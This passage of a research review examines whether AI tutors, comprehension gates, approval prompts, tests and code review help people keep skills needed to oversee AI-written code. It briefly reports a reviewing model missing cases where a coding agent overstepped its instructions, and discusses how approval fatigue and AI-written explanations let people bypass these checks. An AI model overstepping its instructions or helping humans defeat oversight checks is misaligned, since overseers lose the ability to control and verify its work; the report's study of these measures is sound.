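3. If the learner is still stuck, it gives a contrasting case, such as two attempts that carry the same label and two that don't.
4. After a fixed number of attempts, it gives the answer to that decision and builds the code around it.

As soon as the learner resolves the difficulty, the tutor returns to the first step for whatever comes next. The design separates how much of the work the AI does from how much the learner must decide first, two things that a simple ban on answers combines. CoMeT can write the whole program, but only after asking the learner to make the decisions.

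In the experiment, 131 adults did three Python tasks, each with a different tutor. One tutor answered freely, one only asked questions, and the third was CoMeT. CoMeT required as much thought from learners as the question-only tutor but frustrated them less, and it delivered finished pieces of work twice as often as the tutor that answered freely. It gave away the full answer in one session in 16, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor, possibly because being allowed to concede a single decision made it easier to withhold the rest. Hou and colleagues compared the tutors on the demands they placed on learners, the help they gave and the frustration they caused, so the results don't show whether CoMeT's users could program better afterwards.

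### The guarded tutor in Turkey

Bastani and colleagues did test their students unaided, in an experiment at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem was similar to a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades.

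Each classroom practiced under one of three conditions. The control classes had their notes and textbooks. A second group had "GPT Base", a plain chat interface to GPT-4 instructed to help solve the problem and follow the student's requests. The third had "GPT Tutor", which was instructed never to provide the full solution. It asked students to show their work before it helped, began with as little information as possible, and gave more if they continued to struggle. When a student gave only the correct answer, it asked for an explanation. GPT Tutor therefore combined several of the mechanisms above, including an attempt before help, self-explanation and gradually increasing hints.

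| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| Plain GPT-4, compared with no AI | 13.7 points higher (a 48% gain) | 5.4 points lower (a 17% loss) |
| Guarded tutor, compared with no AI | 36.1 points higher (a 127% gain) | 0.4 points lower (about level) |

Students with the guarded tutor scored more than twice as well as the control group in practice but no better on the exam, so at face value the guardrail prevented harm but did not improve learning. These students wrongly thought the tutor had significantly improved their exam performance, while those with plain GPT-4 did not realise they had done worse.

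The plain version seems to have done harm because students copied from it. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors lowered students' practice scores, but the logical errors had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems, which is what we would expect if students copied the reasoning without absorbing it. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, although arithmetic errors should be easier for high-school students to catch. Students failed to catch the mistakes of an AI that was wrong about half the time, which is a failure of oversight as well as of learning.

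The guarded tutor withheld answers, but its instructions also included correct solutions, common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them, all from teachers. This made it more accurate than the plain version. Bastani and colleagues' evidence of copying suggests that accuracy was not the main reason for the difference on the exam, but the experiment can't confirm this because no group had an equally well-informed tutor that gave full answers.

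A reanalysis also makes the 17% loss less certain. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original estimates, then used statistical methods better suited to a small number of classrooms. The main analysis had thousands of exam results but only 44 classrooms, 13 of which had plain GPT-4. Six of those 13 had teachers with no class in either of the other groups, which makes it harder to separate the AI's effect from the teacher's.

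With the corrections, the p-value for the exam loss rose from 0.020 to about 0.11, with a plausible range from 12.4 points lower to 1.5 points higher. The guarded tutor's advantage over the plain one on the exam was also no longer statistically significant (p = 0.14). The gains during practice remained clear under every method. The guarded tutor's plausible effect on the exam ranged from 4.2 points lower to 3.3 points higher, so a large gain over the control group is unlikely.

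The evidence that the guarded tutor taught students little extra is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protected them from harm. This model's best single estimate for plain GPT-4 is still a loss of 5.4 points, and the data don't show that it was harmless. But the estimated loss shrinks to 2 points without adjusting for differences between teachers. The exam also came only minutes after practice, so it could have missed a benefit that showed up mainly in long-term memory.

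### Hints compared with full answers

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found the harm again with a much stronger model. They recruited 1,222 people online for three short trials. In each trial, a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they solved fraction or reading problems. The fractions assistant already had the solution to each problem, so people could get it just by typing "answer?" After 10 to 15 minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

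In the second and largest trial, people who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final fraction problems, compared with 77% for the control group. The gap was larger in the reading trial (76% compared with 89%) and in the first fractions trial, but the way Liu and colleagues excluded participants from that first trial may have exaggerated its result, which is why they ran the second. Former AI users also skipped more problems in all three trials, although the difference in the second could easily have been chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel unusually slow. An operator who gives up on a confusing bug after two minutes has lost useful persistence, even if their knowledge is intact.

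Participants in the second trial also reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The pattern resembles the Turkish result, in which hints avoided a loss but added nothing over working alone. But these participants chose how to use the assistant, as Shen and Tamkin's did, so compulsory hints might not have the same effect. The groups had similar scores on a three-question pretest, but that test was very easy and didn't measure how much each person wanted to learn.

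*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 275 students worked on a programming task with randomly assigned resources. Some had Iris, an AI tutor that gave hints but withheld full solutions, some had unrestricted ChatGPT, and the rest had ordinary web resources without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither learned more, and withholding solutions made no detectable difference to learning.

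The hint-giving tutor did increase students' intrinsic motivation, which might matter over a whole course. But the ChatGPT users scored about the same as everyone else on the test, so the scores don't support the claim in the university's summary that their smooth progress hides "less learning".

Contractor and Reyes collected this trial and others that compared the unaided test scores of students who had used AI with those of students who had not. Five of the trials tested both constrained and unconstrained AI use. The table shows each group's result relative to the students without AI, in standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 would move an average student past about 58% of the control group.

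| Subject and place | Constraint | With the constraint | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Turkey | Hints only, with teachers' solutions built in | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| Java programming, Munich | Hints only | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Construction engineering, undergraduates | A structured sequence of prompts | +0.86 | +0.09 |
| Economics, Berlin | No AI for the first ten minutes of reading | +0.13 | +0.34 |
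| Esperanto, Nottingham | Written advice on using AI to learn | −0.12 | +0.04 |

The constraint helped in Turkey, though there are doubts about that analysis. It also appears to have helped a great deal in construction engineering, but that trial had only 95 students, so an effect this large needs to be replicated before anyone builds a product on it. In the other three trials, the constrained group scored slightly or moderately below the unconstrained one, though the differences may be due to chance.

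In the Berlin study, students who had to read for ten minutes before using the tutor gained less than those who had it throughout. This is some evidence against any rule that people must work alone before they can use AI, but reading is not the same as attempting a problem, so the study didn't test productive failure. In the Nottingham study, the constraint was only advice. Students who received it pasted fewer questions into the tool but scored no higher, so changing how people use a tool doesn't necessarily change what they learn.

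A constraint may help people learn more if it requires them to produce something. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in secondary schools that required some students to take notes while using AI for reading comprehension. These students scored 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations higher than students who used the same tool without having to take notes. A coding tool could similarly require the operator to write a short record of each design decision.

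### When unrestricted AI helps

The unrestricted groups in the table did not do badly overall. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 trials and found that students who had some form of AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on unaided tests than those without it. The three coding trials in the pool found no significant loss from using AI. One of them, with learners aged 10 to 17, found almost no difference immediately, but a week later the AI users had a marginal advantage in changing existing code. The pool excludes working professionals, so it leaves out Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

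In their own trial, Contractor and Reyes asked 211 undergraduates to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those who could use any AI tool scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The tool was ordinary ChatGPT, with no educational guardrails. Most of the students who used it asked it to explain things, and few used it only for the writing.

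The timetable may have helped. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to study, and nobody could end the session early, so students gained little by rushing. On average, the AI users spent as long as the others but did more reading and searching and less writing. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, by contrast, the ChatGPT users finished their programming problems in about two-thirds of the time and remembered less. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI lowered exam scores mainly for those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored just as well.

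Evidence from everyday use is similar. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. Neither that study nor the Chinese one assigned students to work slowly, and diligent students would probably learn more at any speed. Still, if AI does harm partly by letting people stop early, a guardrail could help by getting them to spend some of the saved time on understanding the work. Employers would then have to accept a smaller increase in speed.

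### A whole term with AI

The largest trial lasted much longer than a study session and found that students learned more than the control group. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, followed 7,200 students in applied science, technology and mathematics courses. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. About half of the instructors, chosen at random, introduced the tools immediately, and the rest waited a term. Students took exams without AI, and Li and colleagues compared the classes' results with those from earlier years.

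Exam scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when Li and colleagues analysed whole classes, and by 0.32 when they analysed individual students. The uncertainty ranges from barely above zero to about half a standard deviation. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before receiving an answer, much as the guarded tutor in Turkey did. Students with the tools scored higher than the control group in this study, whereas those in Turkey only matched theirs.

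Those requirements may have contributed, but so may other parts of the instructors' designs, which included 33 types of activity, such as practice exams, simulations and role-play with AI characters. The average class used AI for three different teaching purposes, and students most often praised the extra practice. Although the trial had 7,200 students, it assigned them by whole class, which made it too small to distinguish the effects of different designs. Many students in the control classes were presumably using chatbots on their own, even without the instructor's tools.

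The instructors could also keep adjusting their tools, and some had to. One changed the instructions several times because the AI "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions". A company could fairly easily copy the requirement to attempt and explain, but would find it harder to copy an instructor who knows the students, reads their questions and changes the exercises.

Isolating the effect of withholding answers would take a simpler comparison. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes one within a single course. One group would have no tutor, another would have a tutor that withholds answers, and a third would have a version that explains them. Students would take a test without the tutor two weeks after finishing the unit.

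## Does having to explain AI code before using it work?

For AI-written code, the closest thing to such a comparison is the trial of VibeCheck, an add-on that keeps the code out of a program until the user has explained it. Sankaranarayanan gave one group of novices an AI with VibeCheck, a second group the same AI without it, and a third group no AI. The novices who used VibeCheck were much better at repairing their programs afterwards than those who used the AI without it. It is less clear how much of that benefit came from explaining the code, or whether it would carry over to other code.

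### How the gate works

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code in a side panel of the editor. Clicking "Apply" would normally merge the code into the open file, but with VibeCheck running, it opened the window where the user had to explain the code's causal logic and how it handled state updates. "State" is the information a web page holds at a given moment, such as the courses a student has picked so far.

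OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers. Sankaranarayanan chose another company's model because models tend to favour their own style of output. A score of at least 3 out of 5 released the code. After a lower score, GPT-4o commented on what was missing without giving the answer, and the user had to try again.

The grades follow the SOLO taxonomy, which ranks answers by how well they connect ideas. The paper's example answers, paraphrased here, are about code that enrols a student in a course.

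| The user's explanation | What it shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I added a button, and clicking it puts the course on the list | Restates the request (score 1) | Fails |
| A function sends the course to the database, then the display changes | Names the steps but not why they come in that order | Fails |
| The word "await" makes the program wait for the database to confirm before it changes the list, so the screen and the database can't disagree | Explains how the parts interact (score 3) | Passes |
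| The program changes the screen first, but changes it back if the database request fails | Explains what happens when something goes wrong (score 5) | Passes |

Both failing answers are true. The second even has the steps in order, but someone could write it without knowing what would go wrong if the program didn't wait.

The 26 gated novices reached the gate 172 times, or six or seven times each, and needed 2.4 attempts on average to get through. In 62% of the rejected answers, they repeated their request or the names in the code without explaining any cause. About half of the encounters took exactly two attempts, with the user passing after reading GPT-4o's comment on the first answer, so the gate provided some tutoring as well as a test.

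### What the novices built and repaired

The 78 participants were 53 undergraduates in computing and related subjects and 25 recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They could write a loop and a function in JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the framework they had to use. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 participants to each group and gave everyone up to 90 minutes to build a web application in which students search for courses, enrol, and get a warning when two classes clash.

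For the repair test without AI, the experimenter removed the word "await" from each program's calls to the database, along with the code that undid an on-screen change if the database request failed. On a slow connection, a course would now appear on the student's list, then vanish when the page reloaded.

| Group | Average building time | Average score on automated tests of the program | Repaired the fault without AI |
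|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 88.4 minutes | 65.2% | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Unrestricted AI | 48.2 minutes | 92.4% | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI with the gate | 64.6 minutes | 89.1% | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The repair rate was 38 percentage points higher with the gate than with unrestricted AI. Because the groups were small, the 95% interval is wide, running from roughly 14 to 63 points. The true benefit could be modest or very large, but it is unlikely to be zero. The paper reports only an overall test of the three groups, but comparing these two directly with Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01.

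The gated group did 8 points worse than the manual group, with an interval from roughly 33 points worse to 18 points better. The gate could therefore preserve everything people learn by writing code themselves, or lose a large part of it. Sankaranarayanan concludes that the gate "successfully mitigated" the harm, which is fair as a comparison with unrestricted AI, but the results don't show that explaining code is as good as writing it.

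The gate added 16.4 minutes to the average building time, an increase of about a third. (The paper's figure of 14.2 minutes is the median time people spent at the gate.) Across the group, that comes to about 43 minutes of extra work for each additional person who could make the repair. An online shop would accept that extra work for its payment system, but probably not for a prototype it plans to throw away next week.

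Ten of the 26 gated novices failed the repair, although they had all passed the gate several times. An employer who treated those passes as proof that someone could maintain the code would have been wrong about more than a third of this group. One of the ten kept giving explanations that only restated the code, which Sankaranarayanan mentions as a possible case of gaming the gate.

Several of the published figures are inconsistent. The reported chi-square for the repairs is 13.8, but the counts give about 12.7, which is still clearly significant (p = 0.002). The automated score came from 12 equally weighted checks, so every individual score should be a multiple of 8.33, but none of the five listed (72, 82, 90, 95 and 98) is. The manual group's programs scored 65.2% on those checks, but the paper also says the group had met only 42% of the requirements.

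None of these discrepancies overturns the main result, but they are a reason to want the raw data, which the paper's list of released materials doesn't include. The paper's header names this year's Learning at Scale conference, but the paper isn't on the conference's *Full Research Papers* list, which also covers work in progress and demonstrations.

### A question that matched the fault

The window's question was about state updates, and the fault was in a state update, so gated novices had already practised explaining the kind of logic that broke in the test. The sample answers also covered the two things the experimenter later removed. The answer that earns a 3 explains what "await" does, and the one that earns a 5 explains how the program reverses a failed change.

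Among the gated novices who fixed the fault, 64% said they knew where to look only because of the gate. Sankaranarayanan counts this in the gate's favour, perhaps rightly, but people would say the same if the window had simply given them a hint. The novices with unrestricted AI mostly searched the code that draws the screen, so a hint to look at the data would have helped them too.

A fault somewhere else would have been a better test. For example, the application also had to compare class times and allow back-to-back classes. If the gated novices were also better at repairing a mistake in that comparison, it would suggest that explaining the code had made them understand the whole program.

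The overlap can be useful, though, because whoever sets up a gate should ask about the part most likely to cause trouble. If the shop's operator has to explain why a second payment attempt can't charge the customer again, and the retry code fails that night, it's good if the question helps them find the fault. The trial is reasonable evidence that a gate can prepare people for a foreseeable fault in code they have just merged. It doesn't show that they became better programmers, because they repaired only their own programs.

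The timing also made the code easier for everyone to remember, because the repair began immediately after the building stage. Faults in real software often appear months after anyone last looked at the code. Sankaranarayanan says nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. Even a retest after two days, like the one Bergh and Vassar gave their students, would have helped.

The comparison with the manual group is weaker still. If those novices really met only 42% of the requirements, they had less code to search, which should have made the fault easier to find. But some may not have finished the enrolment feature that the experimenter was about to break. The paper reports that everyone in the two AI groups had a working version, but doesn't report this for the manual group.

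Some people in the manual group may have used AI. The add-on flagged pasted text of more than 20 characters, and the experimenter checked screen recordings for a random tenth of participants. Neither check would catch someone copying short lines from a phone. In Shen and Tamkin's pilots, a quarter or more of the people in the no-AI groups used AI anyway.

Even the clean comparison between the gate and unrestricted AI doesn't show which part of the gate helped. The gate made people explain the code, but it also made them stop, read, and take advice from GPT-4o. Novices with unrestricted AI spent an average of 18.5 minutes actively writing or studying code, while those with the gate spent 36.3 minutes, including their time at the gate. Doubling the time people spend thinking about a program might improve their repairs whether or not they have to explain the code.

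The six ungated novices who managed the repair had asked the AI an average of 4.2 questions about how its code worked, compared with 0.4 for those who failed. Sankaranarayanan argues that the gate forces everyone to behave like those six. But those six chose to ask, so the questions may not explain their success. The same doubt applies to the best performers in Shen and Tamkin's study.

### Explaining compared with waiting

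To test whether a gate does more than slow people down, researchers need a comparison group that waits just as long without having to do anything. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) included such a group in an experiment on essay writing.

The 398 participants wrote about the four-day working week. One group had a chatbot that would write text for them from the start, and another had no AI. In a third group, the chatbot would only coach the writer until the draft contained a position and an argument for it, after which it would write text. In the last group, the chatbot switched from coaching to writing at a time copied from someone in the third group, regardless of how much the writer had done. Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages without AI help. Half of the passages misreported a source or drew a conclusion the source didn't support.

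People who first had to contribute spotted the flawed passages about as accurately as people who had only waited, but they were faster and better at saying what kind of mistake a passage contained. Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group later than the others instead of assigning people to it at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Drafting an argument is also quite different from explaining someone else's code.

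People who had to contribute first took about as long overall as those who had the ordinary chatbot. They spent more time writing but less time judging the passages. If the same happened with code, quicker checking later would make up for part of a gate's delay. VibeCheck's trial can't show this because it reports repair times for only a few participants.

In a calculus experiment, *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), some students had to write explanations and received AI feedback on them, as in VibeCheck. They completed about 17 problems on average, compared with 59 for a control group that didn't have to explain. Both groups improved by about nine percentage points on a test of similar problems, but the students who had to explain wrote better explanations of new kinds of problem.

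Requiring people to explain AI code before using it may likewise make them better mainly at explaining code. Operators also have to find the faulty line and fix it without breaking anything else, and they may need to practice that too.

The calculus software showed students a model explanation after two failed attempts. VibeCheck didn't, so a novice who didn't understand the code had to keep rewriting their explanation until GPT-4o accepted it. About 72% of the gated group at first called the gate annoying or an obstacle.

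Small differences of this kind seem to matter. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tried six ways of slowing people down while they wrote with a chatbot. All six made the work longer and more demanding and made people feel that the result was more their own, but only some helped memory. With 24 participants, the study is too small to rank the six, but it suggests that obstacles don't necessarily help people learn.

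### Seven things to do before using the code

In an earlier study, *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave 82 undergraduates from a data structures course four exercises on stacks and queues, two ways of storing items in order. An AI gave everyone the same solution to each exercise. One group of 11 could use the code at once and had a detailed explanation beside it. Each of the other seven groups, of 10 or 11 students, had to complete a different activity before using the code.

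| Activity | What the students had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guided write-over | Type over each line while reading notes on it | One of the slowest, at about 17 minutes compared with 10 for the baseline |
| Code puzzle | Put scrambled lines back in order | Average unaided score of 54.1 |
| Verify and review | Find and fix three or four planted errors | Frustration of 72.7 out of 100, compared with 46.7 for the baseline |
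| Interactive pseudocode | Turn an outline in plain language into code | Students found it more physically demanding than the baseline |
| Explain before usage | Answer three to five questions about parts of the code | Not among the three highest scores |
| Lead and reveal | Work out each step of the solution before seeing the line that does it | Average unaided score of 58.3 |
| Trace and predict | Step through the code and predict the values it would produce | Average unaided score of 54.1 |

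Afterwards, the students wrote two similar programs from scratch without AI. The group with no compulsory activity averaged 31.5, nearly the lowest of the eight groups, even though it had an explanation for everything. The coding agent that Balepur and colleagues tested also showed users every edit and summarised what it had run, but this didn't prevent the loss of understanding. So showing people an explanation doesn't seem to be enough.

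Lead and reveal looked best, at 26.8 points above the baseline after adjusting for an earlier test (p = 0.058). Because making seven comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, Kazemitabaar and colleagues required a p-value below 0.007, and none of the seven activities came close. A 27-point gap would be remarkable if real, but with ten or eleven students in each group and widely varying scores, luck could have produced it. The researchers estimated that they would have needed 153 students to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size.

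The activity closest to VibeCheck was "explain before usage". An AI picked important parts of the code, asked about them, and graded each answer from 0 to 5, much as GPT-4o did. Students had three attempts and then saw the correct answer. Some said the questions made them think harder, but one complained of learning "just little bits" of the code. VibeCheck's broad question about causes may avoid that problem by making people connect the parts. Or its users may have done well because their test closely matched the question. The two studies measured different abilities in different students, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

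The planted errors are the most interesting part for training supervisors, because supervisors have to find faults in AI-written code. Students disliked the exercise. Several said the mixture of right and wrong code confused them, and one missed having a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program run step by step. Another said the hints turned into "straight-up corrections". The frustration result had a p-value of 0.035, which is also above the 0.007 threshold, but the students' comments suggest the frustration was real.

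The test, however, measured only how well students could write code, so it couldn't show whether hunting for errors had made them better at finding them. In a fairer trial, people with more experience would do the activity with a debugger, then look for errors in code they hadn't seen.

In a follow-up, 42 students each tried three conditions: no compulsory activity, a revised lead and reveal, and a revised trace and predict. The revised lead and reveal required written answers instead of multiple choice. The revised trace and predict also had students explain what parts of the code were for. This time, the students filled in missing lines of similar programs.

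| Condition | Average time with the AI's code | Average unaided score | Correlation between confidence and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compulsory activity | 8 minutes | 57.6 | 0.16 |
| Lead and reveal | 14 minutes | 55.0 | 0.26 |
| Trace and predict, with explanations | 21 minutes | 64.3 | 0.15 |

The activity that scored highest in the first study scored lowest in the second, although again the differences in score could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). It seemed to add 27 points in the first study and subtract two or three in the second, so its effect is probably much smaller than the first study suggested.

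The last column covers how well students judged their own ability. An operator who knows the limits of their understanding can ask for help, so an activity that improved this judgment would be useful even if it taught no code. After each exercise, the students rated how confident they were that they could write or change similar code alone. Their confidence matched their scores slightly better with lead and reveal. Kazemitabaar and colleagues consider this the technique's main benefit because it was the only one with a significant correlation between confidence and scores (p = 0.017).

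This is thin evidence for the claim. A correlation of 0.26 is weak and not much higher than 0.16. The p-value also fits 84 data points better than 42, which suggests that the analysis treated each student's two test exercises as coming from different people. With 42 data points, a correlation of 0.26 would have a p-value of about 0.10.

### Measuring "epistemic debt"

Sankaranarayanan says the ungated novices had "epistemic debt", meaning they owned working software they didn't understand. The term is a variation on "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts in code that someone will have to clean up later.

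The paper also puts a number on it. It takes a group's average score on the automated tests and subtracts the percentage of the group who could repair the fault:

- unrestricted AI: 92.4 − 23.1 = 69.3
- AI with the gate: 89.1 − 61.5 = 27.6
- manual: 65.2 − 69.2 = −4.0

On this measure, the gate reduced epistemic debt by 41.7 points, but 3.3 of those points came from the gated group's programs working slightly less well. Worse software lowers the measured debt even when understanding stays the same. The manual group's debt is negative, as though its members understood more than they had built, mainly because they hadn't finished.

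The subtraction combines the share of a program's features that work with the share of people who passed a test, and these have no common unit. The repair rate alone is easier to interpret and contains nearly all the information.

Other writers describe a debt without giving a formula for it. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, defines it as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) applies the idea to whole organisations, defining the debt as whatever the software does that none of its maintainers can currently explain. It becomes a problem when something fails and nobody can work out why. People may not notice the gap until then.

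The organisation-level definition is probably more useful for oversight. When a developer doesn't understand a piece of code, it's a nuisance if a colleague does but a serious risk if nobody does. VibeCheck tests one person at a time, so it can't show whether anyone on a team still understands its payment system.

People do recognise their own lack of understanding. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people about AI-assisted programming, 93% agreed that AI had at some point solved a problem for them that they then didn't understand. Only a quarter said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it, and nearly all of them had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. But the 93% figure doesn't distinguish between someone who once pasted in a formula they didn't understand and someone who maintains a bank's software without understanding it.

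### Experienced developers

No one appears to have repeated the VibeCheck trial, or to have tested a similar gate on professional developers. The add-on, the building task and the faulty code are freely available, so repeating the trial would mostly require finding participants who are free for two hours.

Sankaranarayanan accepts that experts might gain nothing from the gate, since guidance that helps beginners can get in the way of people who already know the material, but counters with a study of management consultants in which highly skilled people also relied too heavily on AI when a task was beyond its abilities. The study shows that experts can need protection from over-reliance, but not whether having to explain the code would protect them.

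Experienced programmers can still be new to a particular piece of code. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were mostly veterans, but the library was new to them. Having to explain AI code before using it might therefore help a senior engineer who has just moved to the payments team, but waste the time of the colleague who designed the team's system. A trial with professionals would need to include both engineers who are new to the code and engineers who know it well.

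It would also need the gate in a different place. VibeCheck intercepts the "Apply" button, and each novice met the gate six or seven times, roughly once for each main feature. A coding agent edits the files itself and may change hundreds of lines before anyone looks, so the gate would have to come at the commit or the pull request. A developer who has to explain all the changes at once may write an explanation so general that it is weak evidence they understand the code.

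A professional could also ask an AI to write the explanation, and a model that can write the code can usually explain it well enough to score a 3. VibeCheck describes a check for pasted text in the manual group, but none for the explanations people typed into the gate. Even students who want to learn may be tempted to use an AI this way, because they tend to prefer its explanations of code to their own, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025).

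A developer who reads that explanation carefully before pasting it may still learn something, but one who doesn't is just clicking through the comprehension gate, as people do with approval gates. Faking an explanation would be harder in conversation with a colleague who can ask follow-up questions. Some teams already have these conversations when they review each other's code.

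## Do approvals, tests and code review teach anything?

Most software teams already require tests and code review, and coding agents have usually had to ask permission before acting. Each of these guardrails has a person look at the agent's work, and that person might learn from it. If so, operators already get some training every day without extra effort.

### Approving one command after another

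An agent fixing the shop's double charges might ask for approval to list the files in a folder, install a package, run the tests, and run them again after an edit. An operator who looked up every unfamiliar command would learn a fair amount about the system, but the approval prompt doesn't require this, and the work stops until they click.

Most requests are harmless, so an operator who approves without reading usually gets the same result faster than one who reads. After a few dozen prompts, reading starts to feel like wasted effort. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue". Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's later count was 97%.

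A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97 of every 100 requests are safe, a perfectly attentive operator will also accept 97. Anthropic tested whether people were reading with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The AI model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time.

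The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This shows no sign of learning, since the refusal rate should have risen if approving commands taught people to judge them. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

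The testers worked in an artificial project with nothing to lose, and a developer protecting their own database might read more carefully. Anthropic also published these results to justify making auto mode the default in a product it sells. In an earlier article, Anthropic was more cautious, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. In that article's tests, the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

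By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off permission checks at some point or turned off the prompts for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Operators therefore probably lose little practice by using auto mode, because most of them weren't practising before. Reviewing plans may give them more practice. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, and a plan to fix double charges by waiting longer for a reply, for example, gives the operator a design decision to judge. But people also reject plans because they have changed their minds or described the task badly. Anthropic didn't test whether people who review plans get better at it.

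### When the tests pass

Automatic tests can involve the operator even less, since agents commonly write the tests and handle the failures themselves. An operator who writes a test can learn a lot, because they have to decide what the correct behaviour is, for example that both payment attempts should carry the same label.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) examined whether people who get code to pass its tests also understand it. They asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an existing sports web application of about 3,800 lines. The students had 30 minutes to add one feature without AI, then 30 minutes to add the other with GitHub Copilot. Each feature had 13 automated tests. After each session, the students answered eight questions about the codebase, such as which function to inspect for a given bug and what removing a block of code would do.

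| Average result | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, out of 13 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Time on the first part of the feature | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Comprehension score, out of 15 | 7.86 | 7.27 |

With Copilot, the students passed many more tests but understood the code no better. The small drop in comprehension could easily be chance (p = 0.59). Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they started the second feature. That should have raised their second comprehension score and may have hidden a loss from using Copilot. With 15 students, the study could also have missed a fairly large effect in either direction.

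One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, but scored 5 out of 15 on comprehension. Another passed nine tests but got none of the four points for predicting what would happen if code were removed, a skill reviewers need to judge whether a change is safe.

Teachers have long treated passing tests as evidence that a student understands the code, because before AI it was hard to write code that passed without understanding it. Qiao and colleagues argue that this inference no longer holds, and that a pass can become a signal to accept the code without examining it. The online shop's managers could likewise wrongly assume that a junior engineer understands the code because their changes always pass.

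The experiment shows that test results are a poor measure of understanding. It can't show that tests reduce understanding, because the students had tests in both halves and only their access to Copilot changed. Removing the tests might have made them read more carefully, or it might only have let through more broken code.

Among students using Copilot, the eight who scored highest on understanding moved from writing code to inspecting it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. The lower scorers spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's answers, compared with 8% for the higher scorers. But the students chose how to work, so Qiao and colleagues treat the idea that repeated checking improves understanding as a hypothesis to test.

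Experienced reviewers don't seem to think passing automatic checks is enough. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. If a change meant to reorganise code without altering its behaviour had passed its checks, 52% said they would probably accept it from a human author without asking for more explanation, but only 20% said so for an AI. The AI question always came second and its wording mentioned human explanation, so the true gap may be smaller.

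Several respondents had become suspicious of the tests. One used to glance over new tests and now gives them the most scrutiny, because AI can write huge numbers of tests that miss important cases. The test in the payment example has this fault. An operator who asks what a passing test failed to check is practising oversight, but the guardrail only requires the test to pass.

### Code review when an agent wrote the code

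Software researchers have long seen code review as a way to spread knowledge through a team as well as catch faults, and Rahman and colleagues list knowledge transfer among its main functions. Someone who reviews the payment fix can learn how the shop handles repeated requests, so a second person is able to repair that code. The person who wrote the fix can learn from comments such as "each attempt gets a new label, so the payment company will see two purchases", and may remember this when working on hotel bookings.

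That exchange depends on the author reading the comments and learning from them. When an agent wrote the code, the operator can paste the comments into the next prompt. The agent then moves the label out of the loop, and the operator may never learn why the change was needed.

Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, most of them about low-quality AI output in software. One reviewer complained that colleagues were "literally just using you to do their job". Another team had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day, or five each on top of their other work. The researchers found the posts by searching for "AI slop", which favours complaints, so the posts can't show how common these problems are.

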